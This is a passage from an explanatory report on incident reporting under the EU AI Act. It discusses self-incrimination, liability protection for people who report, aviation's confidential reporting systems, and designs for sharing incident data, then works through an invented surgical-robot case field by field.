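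An editor can reduce this risk by linking each claim to its source, recording denials and court outcomes, and giving companies a clear process for contesting an entry. Most of these databases lacked such a process when Rodrigues and colleagues studied them. An EU directive against abusive lawsuits that try to silence public debate also lets courts dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, but it applies only to cross-border civil cases and does not protect an editor who carelessly published a damaging falsehood.

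#### Self-incrimination

A duty to report harm can conflict with the right not to incriminate oneself. In the 1989 *Orkem* competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could require a company to hand over existing documents and answer factual questions, but not to give answers that admitted an infringement. Individuals facing penalties of a criminal nature have a broader right to silence.

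Under the AI Act, the privilege against self-incrimination would still let an authority ask which software version ranked an applicant and demand the test results. The authority could not so easily demand an answer to "Why did you break Article 9?" A question about the root cause falls in between, because a truthful answer may be that the company skipped a required test. Under the Commission's draft form, a report is not an admission. This reduces the conflict with the privilege, but an authority could still use the facts in the report. No court has yet decided how the privilege applies to these reports.

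### The dispute over protecting reporters

Supporters of liability protection argue that fear of blame keeps people from sharing what they know. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws on the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who wants organisations to spend money on learning from failures rather than legal defence. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises a similar argument by Chatzipanagiotis, who proposes separating the AI Act's incident reporting from liability and having independent authorities investigate incidents. People might speak more candidly to an investigator who cannot impose fines, and that investigator would have less reason to overlook a regulator's own mistakes.

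Opponents can reply that victims need those accounts most. A company could report its worst documents early to stop a court from using them. The comparison with aviation is also imperfect, because a pilot who hides a fault may die in the next crash, while the maker of a ranking tool loses nothing when the tool rejects a qualified woman. Even in aviation, good reporting rules did not prevent unsafe design choices at Boeing. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* itself points out that the company's internal culture encouraged those choices despite the industry's emphasis on safety.

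A reasonable compromise is to protect the report but not the underlying facts. A court could not use an engineer's written speculation about the cause, but it could still order disclosure of the logs and test results. This would preserve most of a victim's evidence while letting engineers write freely about what they suspect. The protection would matter especially for the company's internal investigation. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the AI Act does not specifically require system providers to report the investigation's results, although the Commission's draft form asks for the root cause.

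Protection could also depend on good conduct. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes arrangements in which companies receive reduced penalties or immunity if they find a violation through systematic audits, disclose it promptly and correct it, except in serious or bad-faith cases. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), which concerns India, combines mandatory reporting of high-risk incidents with liability protection for reports made in good faith. These are proposals, without measurements of how many more AI incidents companies would report. The case for protection is strongest for near misses, because there is no victim who would lose evidence, and weakest for concealed harm.

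### Confidential reporting in aviation

The US system for confidential aviation safety reports is much narrower than calls for an "aviation model" often suggest. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the system in its guidance document *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA began the programme in 1975 and soon arranged for the space agency NASA to receive the reports, because pilots would trust a body that could not punish them.

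Anyone, including pilots and mechanics, can send NASA a report of an aviation safety problem. NASA can contact the reporter for details. It then time-stamps and returns the part of the form that identifies them, and keeps no copy. It deletes other identifying details before sharing its findings. The FAA does not request the original reports and cannot use them for enforcement. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached this confidentiality.

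The reporter also gets something in return. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still record a violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

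The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes those reports to the relevant authorities with the names included. An AI version on the same terms would cover an engineer who notices that a test almost missed a serious fault, but not a company whose tool has already injured someone. It would therefore supplement the AI Act's mandatory reports, which exclude near misses.

The European Union has a different system for aviation, under Regulation 376/2014. It combines mandatory and voluntary reports in a central repository and bans their use to attribute blame or liability. Aviation safety authorities have full online access. Manufacturers, airlines and other listed parties must apply for information, and an official decides each request. Applicants normally receive details only about their own equipment or field, and other information is aggregated or anonymised. Each country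 must publish a yearly review of the totals, trends and action taken.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends a similar approach for Article 73, because the regulation shows that lawmakers can require reporting without punishing those who report. But the regulation's ban on attributing blame would be hard to copy. Market surveillance authorities both receive AI Act reports and enforce the law, so they would have to pass the reports to a separate body or promise not to use their own files for enforcement.

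### Designs that permit some sharing

These designs solve different problems, and a knowledge base can combine them.

| Design | What it makes possible | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Layered access | Each reader gets the fields they need | Someone has to judge requests and keep the permissions up to date |
| Removing identities | Wider circulation of individual cases | Duplicates are harder to find; rare cases may remain recognisable |
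| Aggregate publication | Public totals and trends | Too little detail to reproduce a fault |
| Trusted intermediary | Rivals can contribute without seeing each other's raw reports | An independent body needs money, skilled staff and everyone's trust |
| Confidential reporting | More reports of mistakes and near misses | Authorities cannot use the reports for enforcement |

Aviation analysts can learn from a near miss without knowing the pilot's name. Removing identities would work less well for AI records if it also removed product names, because auditors need to know which product and version was involved. A good rule is to remove information that identifies people but keep the product details wherever the law allows.

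*Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests replacing free text with categories broad enough to contain several reports each. It also suggests varying the level of detail depending on whether a report is for the public, for reproducing the fault or for a court. Broad categories suit publication, but investigators still need the narrative because a label such as "injury" can mislead, as the FDA's reports showed.

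Even totals can reveal information about individual patients when the numbers are small. If an authority publishes that a robot injured 14 patients in a country, and a separate table shows that 13 of them were outside one region, readers can work out that one was injured in that region. Hiding all small numbers would protect that patient, but it could also hide harm to a small ethnic group. The authority can combine several years or regions until the group is large enough to publish.

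### An invented record, field by field

Suppose that in October 2029 a surgical robot removes a skin tumour from a 58-year-old patient at a small hospital. The robot's vision software, supplied by another company, misjudges the tumour's edge, and the patient needs a second operation. The manufacturer's tests show that the software misplaces the edge in 1% of operations on light-skinned patients and 5% on dark-skinned ones. An engineer had warned of this in 2028. Investigators also find an unrepaired security flaw in the robot's remote maintenance system.

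The Act does not prescribe who sees each field. This is one workable division:

| Field | Public | Supplier of the vision software | Notified body | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot model and version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Date and hospital | Year and country | What it needs to find its logs | Yes, if relevant | Yes |
| Patient's age, health and skin colour | No | No | Only relevant facts, without the name | What the case requires |
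| Account of the event | Short summary | Technical account | Full account, without the name | Full account |
| Suspected cause | Yes, marked "probable" | Yes, with technical evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Vision software's name and version | Yes, once confirmed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Error rates by skin colour | Percentages and group sizes | Percentages and test method | Results, and data if needed | Results, and data if needed |
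| Training data and source code | No | Its own only | Data if needed; trained model as a last resort | Data if needed; source code as a last resort |
| Security flaw | After the repair | Immediately, if its software is affected | If relevant to the certificate | Yes, for selected staff |
| Engineer's warning | No | No | The risk, without the source | The warning; identity for selected staff |
| Number of operations | Rounded total | Total for its software | Exact | Exact |
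| Repair | New version and advice | Technical details of its part | Details and new tests | Details and new tests |

The error rates are the most useful field for an outsider because they show the discrimination without describing the injured patient. The supplier gets the test method but not the patients' images. The manufacturer may have used sensitive data from those images under Article 4a, which forbids passing that data on, so the supplier would have to repeat the test with images it can lawfully use.

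The notified body should see more than the supplier because it has to decide whether the robot's certificate is still justified. If the authority finds a breach, the Act requires it to inform the relevant notified body. The notified body's access still needs limits, because it has no use for the engineer's name and its staff may work with competing manufacturers.

Access should also change over time. The public could learn of the security flaw once hospitals have installed the fix, and the authority could replace "probable" with a confirmed cause or a correction. A log of who opened each field would help trace leaks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency already restricts its reporting system to staff who work directly with the reports, according to the agency's *Occurrence Reporting* page.

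None of the four columns covers the injured patient. Data protection law gives the patient a right to their own personal data, but not to the manufacturer's tests. To get those, the patient would probably have to sue under the Product Liability Directive and ask the court to order disclosure. The product version and the difference in error rates in the public record could make the claim plausible enough for the court to grant the request.
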